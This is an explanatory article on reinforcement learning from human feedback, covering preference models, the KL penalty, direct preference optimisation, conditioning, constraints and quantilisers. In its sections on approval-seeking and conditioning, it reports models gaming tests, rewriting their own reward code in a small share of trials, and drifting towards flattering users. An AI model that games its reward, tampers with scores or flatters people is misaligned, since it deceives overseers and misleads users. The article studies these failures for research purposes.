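# Human feedback in AI training: reward, conditioning or constraint, and how far human preference measures quality

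## How human judgments become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of what it writes. A language model first learns to predict text, much of it from the web, which is a different task from answering a question helpfully and safely. Developers therefore train the model further by having people compare its outputs and adjusting it to fit their choices. The method took its present form in two papers. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used it on Atari games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, and Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied it to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*.

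Researchers disagree about how to use human judgments in training. A developer can treat a judgment as a reward to maximise, as evidence about which outputs are good, or only as a limit on what the model may write. How much the choice matters depends on how well human preference tracks correctness, usefulness and safety.

### From one choice to a score

Suppose a user asks how to fix a dripping kitchen tap. The model produces two outputs. Output A explains how to shut off the water, take off the handle and replace the washer. Output B gives the same steps except shutting off the water. A rater reads both and picks A. The record of that choice is called a preference label.

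For practical reasons, raters compare outputs rather than grade them. Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons were easier for people in some settings and no less useful for learning what they preferred. In an earlier version of their work, Ziegler and colleagues asked raters to score outputs from 1 to 10, but good raters used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the model's outputs changed. Ranking several outputs together also yields more comparisons for each output read. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine outputs per prompt for OpenAI's InstructGPT models, and a ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairs.

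People can judge only a small part of what a model writes during training. Ziegler and colleagues collected at most 60,000 labels per task, while the model in training produced two million outputs. Researchers therefore use the labels to train a second model, the preference model (or reward model), which takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from a language model by removing its last layer, which picks words, and training it to return a score instead.

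The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two outputs, the probability that a rater prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If the preference model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 0, the formula predicts that a rater will choose A 88% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other. During training, the loss for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. In this example, the loss is 0.13 if the rater picked A and 2.13 if the rater picked B. Compared with a 50% prediction, a confident prediction raises the loss far more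 when it is wrong than it lowers the loss when it is right.

Under the formula, raters almost never err when the two scores are far apart. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic and assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95%.

The formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to the score of every answer about the tap would not change any prediction. A preference model trained only on comparisons therefore learns which answers raters prefer and by how much, but not whether any of them is good enough. Setting a pass mark requires other information, such as raters' judgments of whether an output is acceptable.

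### From scores to a new policy

The model in training is called the policy because it defines a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. It starts as a copy of the reference model, which in the usual pipeline has already learned from example answers written by people. The policy writes an output to a prompt, the preference model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), changes the policy slightly to make high-scoring outputs more likely. No person reads these outputs as they are produced, so the rater who chose A affects them only through the preference model, which may now give higher scores to answers about boilers and fuse boxes that also begin with a safety step.

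The aim of the training is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where x is a prompt, y an output, π the policy and π_ref the reference model. The first term is the average score of the policy's outputs. The second is the KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the reference model. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) takes the logarithm of how much more likely the policy makes each output than the reference model did, and averages it over the policy's outputs. If the reference model gives an answer 1% of the time and the policy gives it 20% of the time, that logarithm is about 3. With β at 0.1 the answer bears a charge of 0.3, and the change pays only if the answer scores well enough to cover it.

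Ziegler and colleagues set β at 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. They used the penalty to keep the outputs varied and to keep the policy among the kinds of text on which the preference model's scores are meaningful. In their writing tasks, the penalty also helped define the goal, since raters judged only the style of a passage and the penalty kept it coherent and on topic. When they dropped the penalty and trained for cheerful text, the policy produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". This is an extreme case of overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

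A bug in the same project showed the separate effects of the reward and the KL penalty. A code change flipped the sign of both. Flipping only the reward would usually have led to gibberish, but with both flipped, the policy kept writing fluent English. Raters had instructions to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the policy learned to write only that, overnight while the researchers were asleep.

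The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each output by e raised to the score divided by β, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) uses the same formula to treat the training as a Bayesian update. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) rearranged the formula to express an output's score as β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and under the reference model, plus a constant that cancels when two outputs to the same prompt are compared. Direct preference optimisation puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the policy directly on the preference labels, without a separate preference model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the comparison with the reference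 model implicitly includes the KL penalty, so the penalty still applies.

### Reward, conditioning and constraint

Developers can use preference labels without maximising anything. In the dripping tap example, with invented numbers, the reference model on its own writes a careless answer like B 60% of the time, a careful one like A 39% of the time, and a careful one that also praises the user's question 1% of the time. Raters like a little praise, so the preference model scores these three kinds of answer 0, 2 and 3 respectively.

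| Use of the judgment | Careless | Careful | Careful, with praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| Reward, β = 1 | 16% | 78% | 5% |
| Reward, β = 0.1 | 0% | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| Conditioning | 46% | 53% | 1% |
| Constraint | 0% | 97.5% | 2.5% |

When the judgment is used as a **reward**, a higher score is always better, and only the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference model. With a heavy penalty, most answers are careful and few contain praise. If the penalty is light, the small extra score for praise almost entirely determines which answers the policy gives, so answers with praise become the most common, even though the reference model hardly ever wrote them.

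**Conditioning** treats the judgment as evidence. The developer samples from the reference model's distribution, given that the output receives a stated judgment. In the table, the judgment is that a rater prefers the output to a careless answer. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a careful answer wins that comparison 88% of the time, one with praise 95% of the time, and another careless answer half the time. Multiplying each answer's original share by its chance of winning, and rescaling, gives the figures shown. Praise stays rare because it was rare in the reference model. Many careless answers also remain, because beating a careless answer is weak evidence of care. A more demanding judgment would remove more of them. One practical method is conditional training, which *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) uses while the model is first learning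 from text. The model learns to predict text that follows a label of its rating, and the developer later attaches a good label to the user's prompt.

Under a **constraint**, the judgment sets a limit that outputs must satisfy, with no credit for exceeding it. The last row of the table keeps the reference model's answers that score at least 1 and discards the others. This removes careless answers, but answers with and without praise stay in their original proportion of 1 to 39 because both pass. Something other than the judgment must determine the choice between them. Here it is the reference model's probabilities, but it could equally be a second objective.

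*Safe RLHF* (2023) combines a reward with a constraint. Raters' comparisons for helpfulness train a reward model, and their comparisons for harmfulness train a separate cost model. The policy is then trained to maximise the reward, less the usual KL penalty, while keeping its expected cost below a limit. Training alternates between updating the policy and updating a weight on the cost, called a Lagrange multiplier, which grows while the average cost is above the limit and shrinks while it is below. Because the limit applies to the average, a harmful answer can pass if enough harmless ones offset it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later variants with stronger guarantees, including one that requires the limit to hold with high statistical confidence.

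The word "constraint" can mislead because many papers also use it for the KL penalty, which limits how far the policy may move from the reference model and doesn't use raters' judgments.

### Agreement and validity

All three uses depend on the labels, which people can check for agreement and validity. Agreement is how often raters give the same judgment. Validity is how well a judgment tracks the property it is meant to measure, such as whether the advice about the tap is correct.

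Raters can agree on a wrong answer. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) notes that raters' mistakes can be correlated, because people who share a misconception will make the same error and a confident tone can persuade many raters at once. Hiring more raters does not fix these errors. If nine raters in ten prefer a false answer, a preference model that fits their choices scores it about 2.2 points above the alternative, and more labels only make the estimate of that gap more precise.

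The summaries of Ziegler and colleagues are a milder case. Raters preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news articles, but the model was mostly copying whole sentences from the source. The researchers suspected that raters had looked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. The test worked, since 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries were accurate when the researchers checked them. But the raters were still not rewarding the kind of quality the researchers had wanted the model to learn. The researchers also warn against using the same pool of raters to train and evaluate a model, because the raters' approval then shows only that the model has been fitted to them.

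Raters can also disagree without anyone being wrong. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different models, and asks which is better. There is no correct answer to check against. Bradley–Terry scores handle such cases badly. If half the raters love one poem and half love the other, the poems get equal scores, just as they would if nobody could tell them apart.

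A label can be valid as a comparison but give little information about whether the chosen answer is correct. Lambert stresses in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that the chosen answer is often only the better of those on offer, and that every answer in a comparison may be wrong. Output A beat output B because it mentioned the water supply, and the label would be the same if both outputs had named the wrong washer.

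### What supplies the signal in 2026

In the 2022 pipeline, the learned score was based entirely on people's comparisons. Human preference is now one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) divides the rewards used after a model's initial training into scores learned from human feedback, verifiable rewards, and rubrics. A verifiable reward comes from a check that needs no opinion, such as comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution. A rubric is a list of explicit criteria for quality. An AI judge marks an output against each criterion, and the marks are combined into a single score. Rubrics extend training beyond mathematics and code, but they make it depend heavily on the judge. These categories overlap in practice, since a developer can turn an automatic check into preference labels by pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one.

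Lambert's rule of thumb, given in a lecture, is to use verifiable rewards where there is a right answer and preferences where there is none. He writes in his textbook, in an edition that describes the field as of 2026, that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. He reports that many teams new to RLHF leave out human data altogether and use AI judgments or ready-made preference models, partly because human data is expensive (he puts a smaller contract at about half a million dollars). No open model has yet come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. There is therefore little public evidence for firm claims about how far the leading developers still rely on human raters.

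In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several frontier models take the place of human raters and mark each sample answer against a rubric. The median of their marks becomes the target for training a smaller judge, which then supplies rewards to the policy. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) still uses human judgments, but they are further removed from the policy because they help train a model that writes rubrics for long research reports. That model's reward combines a format check, a mark from an AI judge, and a test of whether the rubric ranks the report that human annotators preferred above the one they rejected. Only that test is based directly on human comparisons.

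## The case for using human judgments as a reward

Training a model only to copy people's answers doesn't train it to write better ones. But people can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written. A homeowner who doesn't know how to fix a dripping tap can follow two sets of instructions and see which one stops the drip. If developers train the model on that judgment instead of on instructions the homeowner wrote, it may learn to give better advice than the homeowner could.

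### Judging is easier than producing

Lambert counts this among the core intuitions for why preference data works, and thinks it holds for AI judges as well as people. For example, suppose the reference model writes an unusually good answer 1% of the time, and raters who couldn't have written it prefer it to the usual answer in more than 99% of comparisons. The preference model then scores it about 5 points higher than the usual answer. With β at 1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the good answer by e^5, or about 148, which raises its share from 1% to 60%.

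Training on reward multiplies the probability of each output, so an output that starts at zero stays there. In practice, training can only reward outputs that the policy happens to write. Reward can therefore help a model surpass its raters more easily than its own best outputs. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the announcement of InstructGPT, describes the training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had. This training used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training, which left little room to teach new abilities.

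Easier judging alone doesn't explain why developers need a preference model and reinforcement learning. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that passing the labels through a preference model can only lose information about what raters want, and that sampling from the policy adds none. Direct preference optimisation skips both steps, so it ought to do at least as well. Any policy can also score an output, by summing the log-probabilities it gives to the output's words. Swamy and colleagues prove that, in an idealised case where the preference model can represent the same set of scores that policies can supply and training always finds the optimum, fitting the scores and then maximising them gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly.

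In practice, the longer route of learning a scorer and then applying reinforcement learning usually gives better results. To find out why, Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using the same optimiser for both routes so that the optimiser could not explain the difference. They found evidence against several explanations taken alone, including that the longer route simply keeps the policy closer to the reference model. The best-supported explanation was that a good scorer is simpler to learn from a limited set of labels than a good writer, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that are best according to some simple scorer.

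*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a language model can learn to recognise correct answers without learning to write them. In one experiment, models learned to check Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, but could not find such routes themselves. The difficulty of producing answers therefore doesn't explain why language models trained directly on preference labels often rank outputs worse than separate preference models do, although some researchers had supposed it did.

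The advantage may extend to problems that nobody has judged. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) trained evaluators on easier problems and found that they could still help improve a model on harder ones, without human supervision on the harder problems. But the judge needs to be good enough. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to judge its own answers. Its judgments hardly improved, and using them as a reward did not improve its answers. The same training raised the accuracy of a judge with 32 billion parameters by 10%. These judges were language models, so the result applies to people only by analogy, but it suggests that recognising a good answer can take more knowledge than the writer has.

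### Learning from the model's own mistakes

Example answers written by people don't contain all of the mistakes a model makes. If a model tends to invent part numbers for tap washers, imitating careful plumbers' answers won't directly penalise this, because those answers contain no invented numbers. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, so a preference model that recognises the invention can penalise it. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) add in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that imitation doesn't distinguish important errors from trivial ones. Making up a fact and choosing a different synonym are both departures from the human text, but a reward can weigh them by how much raters mind.

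The theoretical version of this argument is that a learner that acts for itself sees its own mistakes and learns to recover from them. Swamy and colleagues doubt that this applies to language models, which can only add words to what they have already written. They make an exception for models that can backtrack, which would seem to include models that write out and revise their reasoning before they answer.

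The evidence is stronger for the narrower claim that a judge should learn from the outputs of the model it will score. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* compared three judges built from the same model by the same method. The judge trained on answers from the model being scored gave better results than the two trained on other models' answers. Lambert reports that labels on outputs from the current model, or a closely related one, matter for human feedback too. This adds to the cost, because labels become less useful as the model changes.

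### Goals without a formula

Many tasks have no score that a program can compute. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed a research programme on learned rewards to address this. Work on summaries shows why a written rule is a poor substitute for a learned reward. ROUGE, a standard automatic measure, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. Stiennon and colleagues found that it agreed with raters about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained by imitation, and about 50% of the time, which is chance level, on summaries from their improved model. When they selected summaries by ROUGE score, quality stopped rising sooner and at a much lower level than when they selected by the learned reward.

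Choosing between two answers also usually takes less work than writing a good one. Ouyang and colleagues used 60 petaflop/s-days of computing in the reward stage for the largest InstructGPT model, compared with 3,640 for the original training of GPT-3. But Stiennon and colleagues still needed thousands of hours of raters' time, and much of their own, to get labels they trusted.

### The summarisation and InstructGPT results

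Stiennon and colleagues worked with Reddit posts that included the writer's own short summary. They collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries and used RLHF to train models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. Raters preferred the smaller model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate such summaries. The RLHF models had learned to write longer summaries, which raters tend to like. After correcting for length, the researchers found that raters still preferred the larger RLHF model's summaries to the originals about 65% of the time. This model also summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, although it had never trained on any.

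The result shows that reward training beat imitation of whatever summaries Reddit users had written. Because the raters didn't write those summaries, we can't conclude that the model outdid what the raters could have written. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that they could not afford the fairest test, in which people spend the same effort writing excellent summaries for a model to imitate.

InstructGPT extended the method to requests from OpenAI's customers. Ouyang and colleagues used example answers to about 13,000 prompts and rankings of outputs for 33,000. Raters preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT's outputs 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples meant to make it follow instructions.

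GPT-3 was a weak baseline because it had not been trained to follow instructions. Comparing InstructGPT with a model trained only on the example answers is a better test of the reward stage, and raters preferred InstructGPT's answers in that comparison about 73% of the time.

In both projects, raters supplied the reward and also the main measure of success. Ouyang and colleagues partly addressed this by hiring new raters who had produced no training data. The new raters preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original raters, so the model had not just learned the original raters' quirks. But the new raters came from the same vendors and could easily share the first group's blind spots.

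Measures of truth gave a mixed verdict:

| Measure | GPT-3 | Example answers only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA | 22% | 21% | 41% |
| Outputs with invented facts, on tasks that supply the facts | 41% | 8% | 17% |

TruthfulQA is a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. In OpenAI's published figures, training on example answers did not raise the score, and the reward stage nearly doubled it. The exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter model that raters had preferred to the full GPT-3. It scored slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size without this additional training. The second row covers tasks such as summarising, where the model should add no information beyond the source text. On these tasks, training on example answers improved the results, and the reward stage reversed part of that improvement. Lin, Gao and colleagues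 later found that the usual combination of example answers and reinforcement learning often makes a model state more falsehoods, and they traced causes to both stages.

Lambert reports that preference training has more recently improved scores in mathematics and in following precise instructions, where a program can check the result. The labels in these cases came from the structure of the task. For example, to teach a model to follow a request for a poem in which every sentence starts with "g", a developer can generate one poem with that instruction and one without it, and label the first as better. These gains are good evidence that training on comparisons works when the labels are valid, but they don't show much about whether human taste provides valid labels.

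### Christiano's defence

Some of the method's inventors never expected human approval to be enough. Christiano (2023) explains their reasons most fully in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He argues that the simplest plausible way to align AI is to have people judge a model's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and to train the model on those judgments. The alternatives he considers include formally defining what humans want. He expects simple versions of the approach to run into trouble because consequences are hard to evaluate and a model might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to stop it.

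He therefore sees RLHF as groundwork for the remedies that interest him, such as having AI systems debate each other or help people evaluate. Those remedies also require training on expensive human judgments. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought such training was impractical, so someone had to show that it worked before anyone could test the remedies. Safety researchers also preferred human feedback because the likely alternative was to train on fully automated rewards, such as winning games or proving theorems, and hope that a capable model would turn out helpful. Developers now combine automatic checks with learned rewards, so that contrast is less sharp.

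One objection to work on RLHF is that it made AI more useful and profitable, and so brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano replies that RLHF mattered little commercially at the time, because imitation worked nearly as well. Critics point to ChatGPT, whose success they credit largely to RLHF, but he thinks training on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect. If imitation does nearly as well, however, training on a reward has only a modest practical advantage, and claims about its performance should be weaker.

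Another objection is that RLHF hides problems, because it removes behaviour that looks bad and leaves behaviour that only looks good. Christiano answers that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that RLHF makes realistic failures easier to produce and study. He also doubts that a reward-trained model is more dangerous than an equally useful one built by imitation or conditioning, but he says he is uncertain and thinks experiments are needed to settle the question.

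### Whether reward training creates approval-seeking agents

Some critics argue that reward training is itself dangerous because it teaches a model to steer its outputs towards what raters approve of, whereas a model that only predicts text is not trying to bring anything about. A sufficiently capable model trained this way might pursue approval for its own sake, by deceiving the raters or tampering with the scores.

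The reply to this charge starts from what the score does in training. In the simplest version of the algorithms that developers use, each update moves the model's parameters θ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\right]$$

The gradient term is the change that would make output y more likely, and the score r determines how strongly to apply it. The score is not part of the prompt, and nothing in the formula makes a high score the model's goal. An update strengthens whatever processes in the model led to the output. A model that tells the user to shut off the water might do so because it represents the risk of a flood, because it has picked up a habit of opening with a safety step, or because it predicts that raters will approve. All three produce the same answer and earn the same score, so high scores in training cannot show which of them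 the model has learned. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people care more about other things, so selection for a result does not guarantee a desire for it.

By the time reinforcement learning begins, language models have already been trained on a great deal of text about it. Defenders of this reply have therefore had to give up one of their early arguments, which was that training would have no thoughts about reward to strengthen because a model would start with no knowledge of rewards.

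The observed cases of models gaming their training do not establish whether the models were seeking a high score. A model that writes code to return the expected test answers, without solving the problem, has exploited a badly specified task, but it may or may not have been aiming at the score. Anthropic ran a more direct test by training a model on tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, up to rewriting the code that calculated its reward. The model rewrote the code in well under 1% of trials. But tampering is an extreme form of approval-seeking, and a model could leave the code alone while still choosing every answer for the approval it expected. Its written reasoning would not be conclusive either, since "this should get a high reward" can be a loose way of saying that an answer is good.

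To establish the charge, critics would need to find models that, after ordinary preference training and without being told to seek reward, reliably choose approval over the task when they cannot have both. They would also need to show that equally capable models trained by imitation or conditioning do this less. Otherwise the fault may lie in the human judgments themselves rather than in their use as a reward. Defenders would need to show that models keep to the task even when they understand how their scores are produced and have a real chance to influence them, because both sides would expect good behaviour from models without that chance.

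## The case for conditioning on human judgments

Supporters of conditioning on human judgments argue that RLHF with a KL penalty is already, mathematically, a form of conditioning, and that this explains its success. They also argue that conditioning is safer, because a model has less room to exploit raters' mistakes if it stays among answers it would have given anyway.

### What happens without a penalty

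Suppose the reference model gives a fair answer to a prompt 60% of the time, a good one 30% of the time and an excellent one 10% of the time, and the preference model scores them 0, 1 and 2. The average score is 0.5. Each percentage point of probability moved from the good answer to the excellent one adds 0.01 to the average, however much has already moved, so a policy that maximises only the average score gives the excellent answer every time.

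Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They argue that neither a better preference model nor a more thorough search would prevent it, because the collapsed policy is the correct solution to the problem as posed. They list cases from translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which training on reward made outputs less fluent or less varied. In practice, outputs can narrow further than maximising the reward requires. In one experiment, researchers gave a model a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 otherwise. Countless different texts would have earned the full reward, but the model learned to mention Paris as often as possible, even though repeats earned nothing extra.

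Korbak and colleagues see two reasons for a model to keep a range of possible outputs, though they accept that someone who wants a translation or a summary may care about only one. First, the probabilities show how uncertain the model is, and in larger models these estimates are fairly reliable. Second, the single most likely output is often poor. Methods that draw several outputs and compare them, for instance by taking the most common final answer from several attempts at a problem, can do much better.

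### The KL penalty as a Bayesian update

For a single prompt, training with a KL penalty maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

The best policy is the reference model's distribution reweighted by the exponential of the score, where Z makes the probabilities add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

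The rearrangement used in direct preference optimisation gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. If we substitute that for r(y) in the first expression, the reference probabilities cancel and leave

$$\beta \log Z \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Z does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π\*.

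When β is 1 in the example, the three scores give factors of 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying these by the reference model's shares gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, which add up to 2.15. Dividing each product by that total gives the β = 1 column below.

| Answer | Score | Reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0 | 60% | 28% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Good | 1 | 30% | 38% | 5% | 0% |
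| Excellent | 2 | 10% | 34% | 95% | 100% |

At β = 1, a collapsed policy, which always gives the excellent answer, scores 2 but incurs a penalty of 2.3, for a net value of −0.3. Leaving the reference model unchanged nets 0.5, and the best policy nets 0.77. At β = 0.25, the collapsed policy's penalty falls to 0.58 and its net value rises to 1.42, almost as much as the best possible 1.44. A light penalty still rules out complete collapse, but it allows a policy very close to it.

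The formula for π\* has the form of Bayes' theorem, which multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how strongly the evidence favours it, then rescales the results to get posterior probabilities. Here the reference model supplies the prior, and the exponential of the score takes the place of the strength of the evidence. Nobody can calculate this posterior directly, because Z is a sum over every possible text. RLHF instead adjusts the policy to approximate the posterior, a technique statisticians call variational inference.

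Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for training language models on preferences. Maximising reward without the KL penalty leads to collapse. Generative distributional control moves a model towards a target distribution without maximising a reward, and it gets results comparable to those of RLHF. They infer that RLHF works because it aims at a target distribution, and that the pursuit of reward is incidental. On their account, a developer can fail either by choosing the wrong target or by approximating the right one badly. But they admit that the account offers little help in choosing β, the weight of the penalty. It also doesn't yet explain why average reward grew roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence in one set of RLHF experiments.

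The equivalence holds only while training includes the KL penalty, as Lambert stresses in *Lecture 10* of his course on RLHF. He reports that developers of reasoning models often dropped the penalty to help the models learn. In his account, training on the model's own samples still favours solutions close to the starting point, but this tendency doesn't define a posterior. The equivalence therefore describes the RLHF of 2022 better than it describes some later training.

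### When the update is exact conditioning

Any score can go into the formula, so the Bayesian form alone doesn't show that training conditions on anything a rater did or would do. Conditioning on approval has an exact definition:

$$P(y \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,P(\text{approved} \mid y)}{P(\text{approved})}$$

This matches π\* if the exponential of r(y)/β is proportional to the probability that a rater approves of y. If β and the constant of proportionality are both 1, the score r(y) is the natural logarithm of that probability. An output that every rater approves of scores 0, and one that half of them approve of scores −0.69. An output that nobody approves of scores minus infinity, so its probability under π\* is zero.

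Yes-or-no requirements are the simplest case. Korbak and colleagues describe a dialogue system that must never curse but is otherwise unrestricted. The probability of approval is 0 for outputs with a curse and 1 for the rest, so conditioning on approval removes the outputs with curses and leaves the relative frequencies of the others unchanged. A developer can sample from the resulting distribution without further training, by discarding each output that contains a curse and drawing another.

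Ordinary preference models produce scores from the Bradley–Terry formula, which have no upper limit, rather than logarithms of approval probabilities. An output with score r beats a rival with score s with probability e^r / (e^r + e^s). If s is much higher than r, this is very nearly e^r / e^s, which is proportional to e^r. So RLHF at β = 1 approximates conditioning on the output beating a rival so good that the output would almost always lose to it. In the dripping tap example, conditioning on beating a careless answer left 46% of answers careless, whereas reward training at β = 1 left only 16%, because the reward is equivalent to a much harder comparison.

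Some supporters of conditioning would make the reward fit the theory by having people estimate the probability that an output has some yes-or-no property, such as being accurate, and using the logarithm of that estimate as the reward. Where this is impractical, they recommend at least bounding the reward, because this limits how far training can change any output's probability.

### A small β as repeated approval

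Developers often set β well below 1. If the score is the logarithm of the approval probability p and β is 0.1, the reference model's probability for each response is multiplied by p to the tenth power, which is the chance that ten independently chosen raters would all approve. The result is still a conditional distribution, conditioned on ten approvals instead of one.

Ten approvals can be good evidence that an answer is correct. If 80% of raters approve of a correct answer and 50% approve of an incorrect one, one approval multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 1.6. Ten approvals multiply them by about 110, because ten raters are unlikely to all miss the same mistake.

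The same arithmetic strengthens any bias that raters share. Suppose two answers are equally correct, but 80% of raters approve of the plain one and 90% approve of the one that flatters the user. One approval multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.125, and ten multiply them by 3.2. If 10% of the reference model's answers flatter the user, the share rises to 11% after one approval and 27% after ten. At β = 0.03, the value that Ziegler and colleagues used for Reddit summaries, the exponent is about 33, and the share reaches 85%. Their scores weren't logarithms of approval probabilities, so the 85% figure is only an illustration. The update counts every approval as new evidence, but each additional rater likes flattery for the same reason, so the later approvals add no information about whether it makes an answer better.

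### Predicting well-rated text

In conditional training, each text is preceded by its rating and the model learns to predict the text, so human judgments are not turned into a reward. Supporters argue that this changes what the model learns to do. It gets credit for predicting text accurately, including the mediocre text that follows a mediocre rating, whereas reward training gives it credit for steering text towards whatever scores well.

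Advocates of conditioning expect a model trained this way to keep more of the variety among good answers. This is useful to someone who wants several suggestions for finishing a sentence, or who wants to read many drafts because what they are looking for is hard to specify. The developer can also choose how high a rating to request. A rating that competent human writers regularly achieve is safer than the highest rating on record, because extreme ratings are more likely to result from some weakness in the raters.

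Supporters of conditioning expect it to perform worse, because learning a whole distribution is harder than learning to produce something that scores well. They also concede that a developer who requests extreme ratings will still get answers that exploit raters, since the highest-rated answers are dangerous whichever method finds them, and that variety matters less for a system that acts in the world than for one that writes text. They expect that solving many of the problems common to both methods will require models that can take feedback on how to generalise. Conditioning is poorly suited to such feedback, because the model would have to depart from its training distribution to follow it.

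One OpenAI model also raised doubts about whether conditioning keeps outputs varied. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate highly rated samples, without a reinforcement learning algorithm, but its outputs were still so uniform that observers wrongly blamed RLHF. This suggests that too much additional training of any kind can make a model's outputs less varied. Supporters of conditioning reply that imitating a model's own best-rated outputs may amount to a step of reinforcement learning. If they are right, text-davinci-002 was a poor test of conditioning, but it also follows that imitating highly rated text doesn't guarantee variety.

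### Quantilisers

A quantiliser formalises the idea of asking for good but not extreme outputs. It ranks the reference model's outputs by score, keeps the top fraction q, and samples from those in proportion to their original probabilities. With q at 5%, it behaves as the reference model does in its best 5% of samples.

This rule comes with a guarantee, which follows from the definition of conditional probability:

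$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{top } q) = \frac{P(\text{bad and top } q)}{q} \le \frac{P(\text{bad})}{q}$$

If the reference model writes a dangerous output once in 10,000 attempts, a quantiliser with q at 5% writes it at most once in 500. This bound holds even if the preference model gives that output the highest score, so it does not depend on the quality of the judgments.

By the same reasoning, exact conditioning on any condition with probability p under the reference model can make no output more than 1/p times as common. In the dripping tap example, the reference model's answers beat a careless one 65% of the time, so no answer could become more than about 1.5 times as common. Reward training with a KL penalty also has a bound, but it is usually too loose to help. If the scores span a range R, an output can become up to e^(R/β) times as common. With a range of 3 and a β of 0.1, that is a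 factor of about ten trillion.

The bound limits good outputs as strictly as bad ones. When q is 5%, an unusually good answer that the reference model gives 1% of the time can appear at most 20% of the time after conditioning. Reward training at β = 1 could raise it to 60% if raters preferred it strongly enough. The bound also depends on the reference model. If that model already gives dangerous advice 5% of the time, the bound at the same q is 100%, so it doesn't limit that advice at all.

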